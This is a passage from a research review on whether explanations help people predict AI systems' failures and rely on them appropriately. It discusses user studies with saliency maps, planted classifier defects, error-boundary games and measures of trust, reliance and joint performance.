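Two other studies asked people to judge what a system was good at, and reached opposite conclusions about explanations. In the competence-ranking study by Alipour and colleagues, people's rankings of four question types had a correlation of 0.921 with the newer system's true ranking when they saw attention maps, compared with 0.611 when they did not.

The gain looks large partly because the rankings had only four places. With an ordinary rank correlation, swapping two neighbouring items in a perfect ranking lowers the score from 1 to 0.8, and also swapping the other two lowers it to 0.6. The newer system was right on 88.35% of questions about actions and 86.63% of those about attributes, so someone who put these two in the wrong order would lose 0.2 for missing a barely noticeable difference. The gain also comes partly from an unusually poor control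 group. People without maps ranked the newer system less accurately than a similar group ranked the older one (0.611 compared with 0.757), which could be chance with only ten people per group.

In *The Illusion of Competence*, the researchers deliberately impaired one ability and tested whether explanations helped people notice. They gave three visual question answering systems images in colour and in greyscale, and kept only items that a system got right in colour and wrong in greyscale. The 160 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, always saw the colour version and didn't know about the change. Half saw only the system's answer, and half also saw its written explanation. Each participant judged 32 items, rating the system's apparent abilities from 1 to 5 after each one.

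The researchers expected explanations to reveal the colour problem, so that people would give low ratings for colour recognition but higher ones for other abilities. Instead, all the ratings of the impaired systems rose:

| Average rating with greyscale input | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognises materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
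| Understands the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Is competent overall | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The explanations often hid the system's lack of colour information by mentioning colours it could not have seen. When asked about the season in a greyscale photograph, one system answered "fall" and gave the reason "the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had probably guessed the colour because trees are usually green.

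However, the explanations did not make people accept more wrong answers. Participants correctly called the greyscale answers wrong 88% of the time without explanations and 90% with them. They could check the answers against the photograph, so the explanations could do little to affect this judgement. The "illusion" was about the system's abilities, and the ratings remained low even with explanations.

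The paper's results for colour images don't support its conclusion that explanations make a system seem more competent regardless of how well it performs. When the answers were right, explanations did not significantly change the ratings of specific abilities, and the average rating of overall competence fell from about 4.5 to 4.3. Much of that drop came from one system whose explanations people found less consistent with the answers and the images.

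The design also made it hard for participants to form a mental model of any one system. Each participant saw a mixture of answers from all three systems, with and without the impairment, and got no feedback. Someone who saw a system fail on one colour question might see an unimpaired system answer the next one correctly. The study shows that people didn't detect the impairment from individual explanations, but they might have detected it after seeing many explanations from the same impaired system.

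### Why the results differ

The four main studies measured different things under different conditions:

| Task | Could people see the output? | Feedback | Control condition | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict failures or outputs | Not before predicting | In practice, for some groups | Same procedure without explanations | None detected |
| Pick the classifier's wrong label | No, but they knew it was wrong | None | Same task without maps | Accuracy fell by 8–10 points |
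| Rank question types by competence | Yes | The visible answers | Same answers without maps | Rankings improved for one of two systems |
| Rate the system's abilities | Yes | None | Same answers without explanations | Ratings of impaired systems rose |

Feedback probably explains some of the differences. People who don't know how a system behaves have to guess what an explanation means, and many seem to assume that a sensible-looking explanation accompanies a correct answer. Feedback can correct this assumption. But feedback can't explain all of the differences, because explanations without it did not detectably harm workers' predictions in the 2018 visual question answering study.

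Another likely reason is that some explanations reveal more about errors than others. In Ray and colleagues' study, ordinary attention maps looked almost the same for right and wrong answers, so even a careful reader could learn little from how relevant the highlighted regions were. Error maps helped somewhat more because the network that produced them had learned from the system's past failures. In the baseball study, the neighbouring images helped because they gave clues to the classifier's answer.

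An experiment with newer models fits this pattern. In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), people saw a model's answer to a question about an image and a written explanation, but not the image itself, and judged whether the answer was correct. Many blind users are in this situation. The researchers added a quality score to each explanation. To calculate it, a second model checked whether the details in the explanation were in the image, and other software measured whether the explanation supported the chosen answer more than the alternatives.

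Showing people the score raised their accuracy by 11.1 points and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. The score gave them evidence from the image that they couldn't otherwise get. They could use it to reject a wrong answer without learning why the first model had made the mistake or when it would make another.

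## Tests with failures built in by the experimenter

When a system fails on its own, researchers often don't know why. They can check whether people predict its failures, but not whether people's reasons are right. To avoid this problem, some experimenters give a system a known defect, show people explanations, and test whether they can predict when it will fail.

The experimenter knows the rule that determines when the system fails, so they can score a person's statement of that rule as well as the person's predictions for single items. They can also produce as many failures as the test needs. Repeating the test with a similar system that lacks the defect shows whether the explanations make people suspect faults that aren't there.

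The experimenter first has to confirm that the system has learned the defect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a cue, such as a small text tag, to the training images of one class. They counted a model as defective only if adding the cue to images of other classes made the model switch its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

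### Snow as a sign of a wolf

The classifier that treats snow as a sign of a wolf comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME. They trained the classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

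The experimenters showed ten photographs with the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight answers were right, and the two errors were on a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

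| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no separate control group, so some students might have noticed the snow because they looked at the photographs twice. The students also never predicted the classifier's answer to a new photograph, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could apply the rule they named.

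A later experiment had a better comparison. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), 60 people watched two AI agents play the game Space Invaders. One agent couldn't see its own ship. Participants said which agent was faulty and what it couldn't see, then studied explanations and answered again. The explanations showed how the scene would have to change for the agent to act differently. Half the participants saw scenes that a neural network had generated, and the other half saw the most similar scenes from past games.

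| | Generated scenes: before | Generated scenes: after | Past scenes: before | Past scenes: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the faulty agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| Also named the exact flaw | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

Both groups had a second attempt, so repetition alone cannot explain the improvement with generated scenes. The fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The 17% could also be due to chance, since random guessing would give 12.5%.

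However, the researchers had chosen the flaw to suit the test. For example, they rejected an agent that was blind to half the screen because people could easily spot the problem by watching it play. The result therefore applies to a defect that people couldn't see without help but that the explanations could show, since the ship stayed where it was in every scene generated for the faulty agent.

### Working around a planted failure in StarCraft

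In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe a study from the DARPA programme in which people used what they had learned about a planted failure to prevent it. Participants defended a base with a squad of marines in a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. They could control the marines themselves or let an AI agent do it.

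The researchers had "poisoned" the agents so that, under set conditions, they stopped attacking and moved towards the enemy. One agent failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. The agents performed poorly in about a third of the waves of attackers.

It is useful to score what people say as well as what they predict, as a rule with two conditions shows. Suppose the agent fails only when there is an enemy in the quadrant and the number of marines is odd, and each condition holds half the time, independently. The agent then fails in a quarter of cases. A player who has noticed only the enemy condition will predict failure in half of all cases and be right 75% of the time, the same as a player who always predicts success. Balanced accuracy separates the two players (83% against 50%), but only the first player's stated rule shows which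 condition they missed.

The explanations came after each round, when players could replay it, see how well the agent was predicting its own performance, and read what would have changed the agent's actions. In one example from XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, the agent would have moved to a certain location if more than two enemies had been in the top half of the screen. A separate causal model, which predicted the agent's actions with over 99% accuracy, generated these statements.

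People played alone, then with the agent, then with the agent after seeing explanations. In the last stage, they chose better when to use the agent, and their scores rose. Many also positioned their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left quadrant so that the agent would keep fighting. This is better evidence of understanding than correctly predicting a failure, because the players had to know what to change to prevent it.

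It is less clear how much of this came from the explanations themselves. An experimenter led each player through the interface, had them read explanations aloud, and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play. The explanations always came last, when people had practiced the most, although Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement before people saw them. The paper doesn't give the number of participants.

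Some players understood the explanations and still rejected them, because no human would fail that way. Others decided after a few failures that the "AI is terrible" and were reluctant to use it. Many described the agent as if it were a person, such as by calling it "scared of the big enemies". A correct explanation therefore had to replace a wrong mental model the player already had.

### Three scenarios with one procedure

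Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky-and-wolf test with proper control groups and ran the same procedure on two classifiers without planted defects. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and analysed about 240 in each of three scenarios:

- A biased classifier, which told huskies from wolves by the background.
- An unfamiliar visual task, in which a classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that lay people can't tell apart by shape.
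- Failure cases, in which a standard image classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers to seven new images. They could look back at the training images during the test. About 30 people in each scenario saw no explanations. Each of six other groups saw a different kind of saliency map with the training images, and an eighth group saw sham maps, which marked whatever stands out to the eye, regardless of the classifier. Nobody saw maps during the test, which ruled out label leakage. In the husky and fox scenarios, the classifier was wrong on half the images, as in Hase and Bansal's tests.

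Four of the methods use the gradient, which measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to a small change in each pixel. A plain gradient map shows the gradient itself, and SmoothGrad averages many of these maps. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The table gives each group's accuracy, averaged over the three rounds. Asterisks mark accuracies significantly higher than with no map.

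| Map seen in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Sham | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |

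Grad-CAM produced an explanation gain of 21 points for huskies and wolves, which shows that people can learn a planted rule from saliency maps well enough to apply it to new images. The gains were smaller for the leaves and the ranking of the methods changed, plausibly because a coarse map is enough to separate an animal from its background, while leaf veins and edges need a finer one. No method helped with the foxes.

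Colin and colleagues conclude from the sham maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, since people with sham maps did slightly worse than people given no explanation in two scenarios and slightly better in the third, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

In all three scenarios, people had to predict the system's output. Here, that amounts to predicting failures only for people who know the right answer. Few lay people can identify the leaves, and many may not be able to tell a kit fox from a red fox, so even the scenario about failures may not have measured whether people could predict failures.

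Colin and colleagues then looked for an automatic measurement to predict which maps help people. The usual test of faithfulness deletes the pixels a map ranks as most important and measures how far the classifier's score falls. Faithfulness on this test was weakly, and possibly negatively, related to usefulness. In the husky and leaf scenarios, the methods that helped people least were among the most faithful. Simpler maps, measured by how well the image files compressed, were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the results for leaves were inconclusive.

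The best predictor of how much the maps helped was how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when the regions were more alike, and the foxes' regions looked alike whichever method produced the map. A map can show that the classifier used the ears, but not whether it responded to their width or their pointed tips. This explanation is reasonable, but it is based on only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways.

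Explanations that describe what the classifier detects, rather than where, should then do better. *VisionLogic* (2025) used the same procedure to compare a new method of this kind with two older ones, replacing the leaves with otters and beavers. People given the new method's explanations had the highest average accuracy in all three scenarios, but the method's advantage over both older ones was significant only in the two scenarios without foxes.

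### Cues that people were not told to expect

People in the husky experiments could easily see the snow in the photographs. Adebayo and colleagues studied a harder case, where users don't know what kind of defect to look for. They trained image classifiers to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and compared them with classifiers without these defects.

In the user study, 200 people assessed classifiers of dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. One group knew which false cues the classifier might be using, and the other did not. Participants saw the classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, TCAV or influence functions. TCAV measured how much the classifier's answer depended on a concept supplied in advance, such as "striped". Influence functions listed the training images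 that had most affected a prediction. Participants then rated whether they would recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Median rating | Sound, not warned | Defective, not warned | Sound, warned | Defective, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

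Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV rejected the defective classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the cue is unknown. But even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the defective classifier a median rating one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions gave both the same median rating.

This kind of rating is also a poor measure of whether people noticed the defect. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Asking participants to predict the answer for the same dog with and without a tag would have measured their understanding more directly.

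Measurements of the maps support the pessimistic conclusion. A map can't highlight a tag in an image that has none, so a user has to come across an image with the cue. Even then, the map may mislead. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps for dog photographs containing a tag with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Maps from defective classifiers scored 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the method, and maps from sound classifiers, which ignored the tag, scored 0.73 to 0.81. A user who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have had little reason to suspect one classifier more than the other. When the cue was a blurred background, maps from defective classifiers scored only 0.29 to 0.35.

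### From planted failures to natural ones

Some natural failures resemble planted ones. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. An explanation method that reveals a planted tag might also have revealed this reliance. But experimenters usually plant a single strong cue that is easy to put into words, whereas natural failures may have several weak causes.

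Sixt and colleagues made the task harder by using pictures of two kinds of abstract animal, which differed in the position of their legs. They also biased the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks, then measured how much each attribute affected the classifier. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its answers, while changing the colour reversed only 7.1% and changing the block shape 3.9%. The 240 participants judged which attributes were relevant to the classifier. Participants given counterfactual images did about as well as those who saw only a grid of example images sorted by the classifier's output, and those given concept-based explanations did worse.

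A person can also know the rule the experimenter planted and still predict poorly, if the trigger is unreliable. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier, one of which was meant to make it label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. This trigger worked only 30.8% of the time, so someone who knew about it and predicted "cicada" for every photograph with a fork would have been wrong about more than two-thirds of them.

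People in that study had to pick the trigger from eight options after seeing software-generated images designed to provoke the error. With the best method, they chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that a new method beat this record, but that visual style triggers, such as a wood-grain texture, remained hard to identify. They describe planted triggers as a "basic sanity check", since not all real bugs are like them. On this view, a method that fails the check is unlikely to reveal subtler defects, and one that passes still needs to be tested on natural failures.

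Direct comparisons suggest that an explanation's success on planted failures often doesn't extend to natural ones. In the study by Colin and colleagues, the maps that worked best on the planted snow rule did not help with the foxes, and the crowd-worker studies of natural errors mostly found small gains or none. Similarly, Charles River Analytics, which led the project behind the StarCraft study, reports that explanations of a pedestrian classifier increased trust and acceptance among 22 participants but did not improve their predictions.

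The team's other study, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021), used an agent that played the arcade game Amidar. The agent had a natural weakness in that small changes to the board ruined its play. The researchers showed some of the 18 participants how unfamiliar each situation was to the agent and how it would perform on altered boards. Acceptance was higher with these explanations (4.02 out of 5, compared with 2.67), but people were only slightly better at predicting how well the agent would perform, and that improvement was inconclusive.

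These studies were small, and they differed from the StarCraft study in other ways besides where the failures came from. A deeper difficulty is that the Amidar agent's failures may not have followed any rule short enough to explain. The team eventually concluded that the agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general strategy. They compared it to an actor who leaves the stage because the script says so and has no idea what to do if the scene changes. The StarCraft players, by contrast, could learn when their agent would fail because someone had written the rule.

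## Trust, reliance and joint performance as rival measures

The explanations of the Amidar agent made people more willing to accept it but barely improved their predictions. A researcher who had measured only acceptance would have called the explanations a success. Many evaluations of explanations measure something other than failure prediction, such as how much people trust the system, whether they follow its advice, or how good the resulting decisions are.

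Trust is a person's attitude towards the system. Experimenters usually measure it by asking how much people agree with statements such as "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food". Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice. It is appropriate when the person follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Joint performance is the quality of the decisions the person and the system make together. If it exceeds what either achieves alone, researchers call it complementary performance.

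Studies don't always distinguish trust from reliance. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, had 1,058 online workers guess people's ages from photographs, most of them with a model's help. They defined trust as the distance between a worker's guess and the model's. This distance measures reliance, and only loosely, because a worker who ignores the model but happens to guess the same age also counts as trusting it. Saliency maps did not significantly change this distance or the workers' accuracy, whether the maps came from the model or were random. The average error was 8.4 years with the model's prediction alone, 8.0 with genuine maps and 8.7 with random ones. Workers still rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the genuine ones.

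For tasks with two possible answers, a formula connects reliance to joint performance. If the system is right with probability a, and the person follows right advice at rate r and wrong advice at rate w, then:

joint accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Failure prediction can affect joint accuracy only by changing the formula's r and w, which also depend on other things, such as what the person knows about the task.

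### Foreseeing a failure and acting on it

A person who expects an AI system to fail may still have good reason to follow its advice. A tourist who knows that a translation app struggles with menus will still order from its translation if the alternative is to guess. And a wine expert can reject an app's bad recommendations without knowing anything about how the app works.

An explanation can also raise trust in right and wrong outputs alike. Suppose it makes people follow 84% of right advice instead of 50%, and 50% of wrong advice instead of 16%. This changes their response bias but not their ability to tell right advice from wrong. If the system is right 80% of the time, joint accuracy still rises from 57% to 77%, because people defer more to a system that is usually right. If they always deferred, it would be 80%.

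People can get better at predicting a system's failures without changing their decisions. The calibrated confidence score discussed earlier helps people predict failures, but even the low-confidence answers are usually right. People who cannot judge the answers themselves should therefore still follow every answer. The score becomes useful to them only if they have another option, such as paying for a second opinion.

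Finally, an explanation can improve decisions by teaching people the task. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the ages at which hypothetical Americans should claim Social Security pensions to receive the most money. After each of ten practice scenarios, participants saw the best ages. One group also read explanations of why those ages were best, and another read "placebic" explanations, which contained no new information. Everyone then did ten new scenarios without help.

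The group with informative explanations made smaller errors in this test than the group with placebic explanations (p = 0.0025), though not significantly smaller than the group without explanations (p = 0.073). It earned larger accuracy bonuses than both other groups. Participants found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying. Shymanski and colleagues treat the test as a measure of people's mental models, but the answers people saw in practice were always correct, so there were no failures to predict and people learned how to time a pension claim.

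### Error boundaries that people can learn

Joint performance depends much more directly on failure prediction if nobody can learn the task. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) created this situation in a game in *Beyond Accuracy*. (Gagan Bansal, the lead author, is neither the Bansal of the specification sheets nor Hase's co-author.) They studied a system's error boundary, the function that gives whether the system's output is correct for each input. This is Chen and colleagues' z with the values reversed.

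In the game, objects of various shapes, colours and sizes move along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin recommends whether to label each one defective. Players can accept the recommendation, which earns 4 cents if it is right and costs 16 cents if it is wrong. They can also press "compute", which always produces the right label but earns nothing. The true labels are random, so players can't learn to recognise a defective object. They can learn only which kinds of object Marvin fails on, such as small circles. Players see the recommendation before they choose, so strictly speaking they are making a correctness judgement, but the recommendation gives no clue to whether it is right.

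With these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 20%. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who always accepts earns nothing on average, while one who knows exactly when Marvin fails earns 3.2 cents per round. The confidence score that was useless to people without another option would be worth 1.5 cents per round here, because players could accept the high-confidence answers and compute the rest.

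One player's choices show how people learn such a boundary. Marvin failed on every small circle. The player first learned to override it on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. After several losses, the player learned to override it on the blue ones too, mistakenly accepted its advice once more on a red one, and then overrode it on every small circle.

Bansal and colleagues recruited 25 online workers for each version of the game. Players earned more when Marvin failed on objects that fit one rule with two conditions, such as "red and square", than when it failed on objects that fit either of two such rules. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Randomness also made the rule harder to learn. When Marvin failed only on objects that fit the rule, the share of players who chose the best action rose towards 100%, even if Marvin failed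 on only 70% or 85% of those objects. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fit the rule and 15% of the others, the share stayed near 50%.

Players in that last version also had less to gain from learning, because accepting outside the boundary earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed there. The researchers also excluded workers whose performance was in the bottom quarter, to remove spam, so the results may overstate how well people learn error boundaries. Still, the results suggest that two equally accurate systems can lead to different joint performance because people can predict one system's failures better than the other's.

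People's knowledge of a system's failures can also go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports a companion experiment in which Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Players did better after the update if it introduced no new errors, but otherwise they did worse than players whose Marvin was never updated, because they had to learn a new pattern of failures.

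An update's compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In a simulated update to a model that predicts deaths in hospital, compatibility was only 40%, although the new version was better overall. Ordinary updates may be less disruptive than this one, which went from 200 training cases to 5,000, but a benefit from explanations measured on one version of a system may still not apply to the next.

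### A prediction task and real decisions

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested whether prediction tasks and ratings favour the same explanations as real decisions. Online workers saw 24 photographs of meals, each with a question such as whether fat made up at least 30% of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time explained its answers in two ways. Some explanations showed four meals the AI considered similar, and others listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Each worker saw one kind of explanation in the first half of the session and the other in the second.

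In the prediction task, 183 workers knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 other workers answered the questions themselves without knowing the fat content. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw only its answers, and 18 had no help.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction task: trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
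| Prediction task: workers who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision task: trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: workers who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

In the prediction task, workers trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals. In the decision task, they trusted and preferred explanations that showed ingredients, even though these left them worse at catching the AI's errors.

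Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. Workers in the prediction task had to study the explanations, and they preferred the kind that took less thought. Those in the decision task could skip a demanding list of ingredients and just accept the answer. The researchers also had 11 people do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations.

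These results challenge failure prediction as a measure, because the prediction task had two possible answers and the right one was known, so predicting the system's answer amounted to predicting whether it would fail. But the reversal was in the ratings, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation in either task.

The two tasks' accuracy results differ only on the AI's errors. On these, workers in the prediction task were right about 40% of the time with either kind of explanation, while in the decision task the two kinds differed by 15 points. The prediction task may have been too hard to reveal a difference, since workers scored 64% overall and could have scored about 75% by always expecting the AI to be right. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind improved workers' predictions.

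The decision task did have such a group. Workers were right 46% of the time without help, 68% with the AI's answers and 74% with explanations as well. The difference between the last two was significant (p = 0.02), but that test treated each worker's 24 answers as independent. Even with explanations, workers did no better than the AI would have done alone.

### A transparent model that hid its mistakes

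People can be good at predicting a model's outputs and still be worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had 3,800 online workers estimate apartment prices in four experiments, nearly all of them with a model's help. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The researchers used three measures:

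- Simulation error is the distance between the model's prediction and the person's guess of what it will be.
- Deviation is the distance between the model's prediction and the person's own final estimate of the price.
- Weight of advice is how far people move towards the model's prediction after seeing it, as a share of the distance between that prediction and their first estimate. It is 0 for people who ignore the model and 1 for people who adopt its prediction.

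In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula had the lowest simulation error (p < 0.001). But on ordinary apartments, their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people whose model had eight features and a hidden formula (p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The second experiment, with prices closer to the American median, produced the same pattern.

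In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they heard about the model. Seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes, and weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two-feature visible formula and the eight-feature hidden one. In the fourth experiment, half the participants read a warning about each unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again reduced corrections among people without the warning, but had no significant effect among those who read the warning. This supports the researchers' explanation that the details of the formula distracted people from how unusual the apartment was.

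The experiments tested whether people could predict the model's outputs, not whether they could predict its failures. To predict the model's error on a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, a person has to notice how the formula treats bathrooms and know that a third bathroom adds little value to an apartment that small. The researchers used the formula in this way to choose apartments on which the model would go wrong. A visible formula can therefore help people who are looking for failures, even if it hinders people who are focused on estimating a price.

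In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two-feature formula gave first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions, even though they hadn't seen those predictions yet. They had probably learned the formula and were applying it themselves. This helps if the formula is good, but people who have adopted a model's method may also make its mistakes.

*From Use to Oversight* describes a similar problem with a writing assistant that occasionally made ungrammatical suggestions. The 48 participants read different descriptions of the assistant and then used it to write a cover letter. Those given a structural picture of the system understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

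### Explanations and acceptance of advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) identified a weakness in earlier evidence that explanations improve joint performance. In nearly all the studies they reviewed, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI and its explanations, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In such studies, an explanation can raise joint accuracy merely by making people more willing to accept the AI's advice.

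The researchers therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

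Workers who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence already achieved complementary performance. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for unaided workers and 84% for the AI. Workers who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer were right 88% of the time, and none of the explanations tested significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

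Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. The book reviews were an exception, as explanations raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise those errors unaided, so they may have learned to be wary of the AI. The evidence about wrong advice is also limited because the AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews in each set and seven of the 20 logic questions.

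The researchers also tried adaptive explanations, which gave reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on doubtful items, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who suspects an error must still find the right answer, which is especially hard when a logic question has three other options. Even so, in the beer review task, 70% of workers who saw adaptive explanations written by an expert said that the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. As in Hase and Bansal's study, favourable ratings could not replace measurements of performance.

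### Paying for help and feeling able to predict

People have nothing at stake when they say they trust a system, so Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured reliance through paid predictions. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Before seeing each result, they predicted whether the tool would succeed, earning 10 cents if they were right. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

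Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, where success would earn them 50 cents. For each diagram, the software drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this procedure, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, and who cared only about their average earnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by 6 cents when the tool's apparent value fell by 20. However, participants had to write the prompts themselves, so they may have bid less because they doubted their skill or disliked the effort.

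Whether the failures were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference to the average bid (23 cents compared with 25, p = 0.16). But an average bid can't show whether people learned where the tool fails. Someone who notices that it fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out. Anthis and colleagues included the failure predictions to keep participants engaged and tested their hypotheses on the bids. Comparing each person's predictions with their later bids would show more directly whether failure prediction guides reliance.

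Asking people whether they can predict a system would be easier than testing them. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire to do this. People rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with six statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." The researchers compared the ratings of 200 people with their success at predicting the outputs of a simple program. The program classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words, so it made systematic mistakes, such as calling "Wasn't good..." positive.

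People's questionnaire ratings of how well they could predict the program had almost no correlation with how many correct predictions they made (r = 0.05, p = 0.478). But a more flexible analysis, which allowed for curved relationships and adjusted for trust and other factors, found that people who felt more able to predict the program made moderately more correct predictions, while those who trusted it more made fewer. These opposite tendencies may have cancelled out in the simple correlation, because people who felt able to predict the program also tended to trust it. Either way, the questionnaire can't replace a prediction test.

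People's feeling that they could predict the system and their actual ability to do so also responded to different changes. Adding random noise to the word scores made their predictions worse without making them feel less able to predict. Heat maps made people feel more able to predict than bar charts with the same information did, but did not significantly improve their predictions. With only 25 people in each condition, the study could have missed small improvements.

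### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it costs | What else affects it | How closely it resembles use | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of trust or predictability | A few questions | How the explanation looks, and the task people have just done | Little, since people only report an attitude | Finding out whether people will accept a system |
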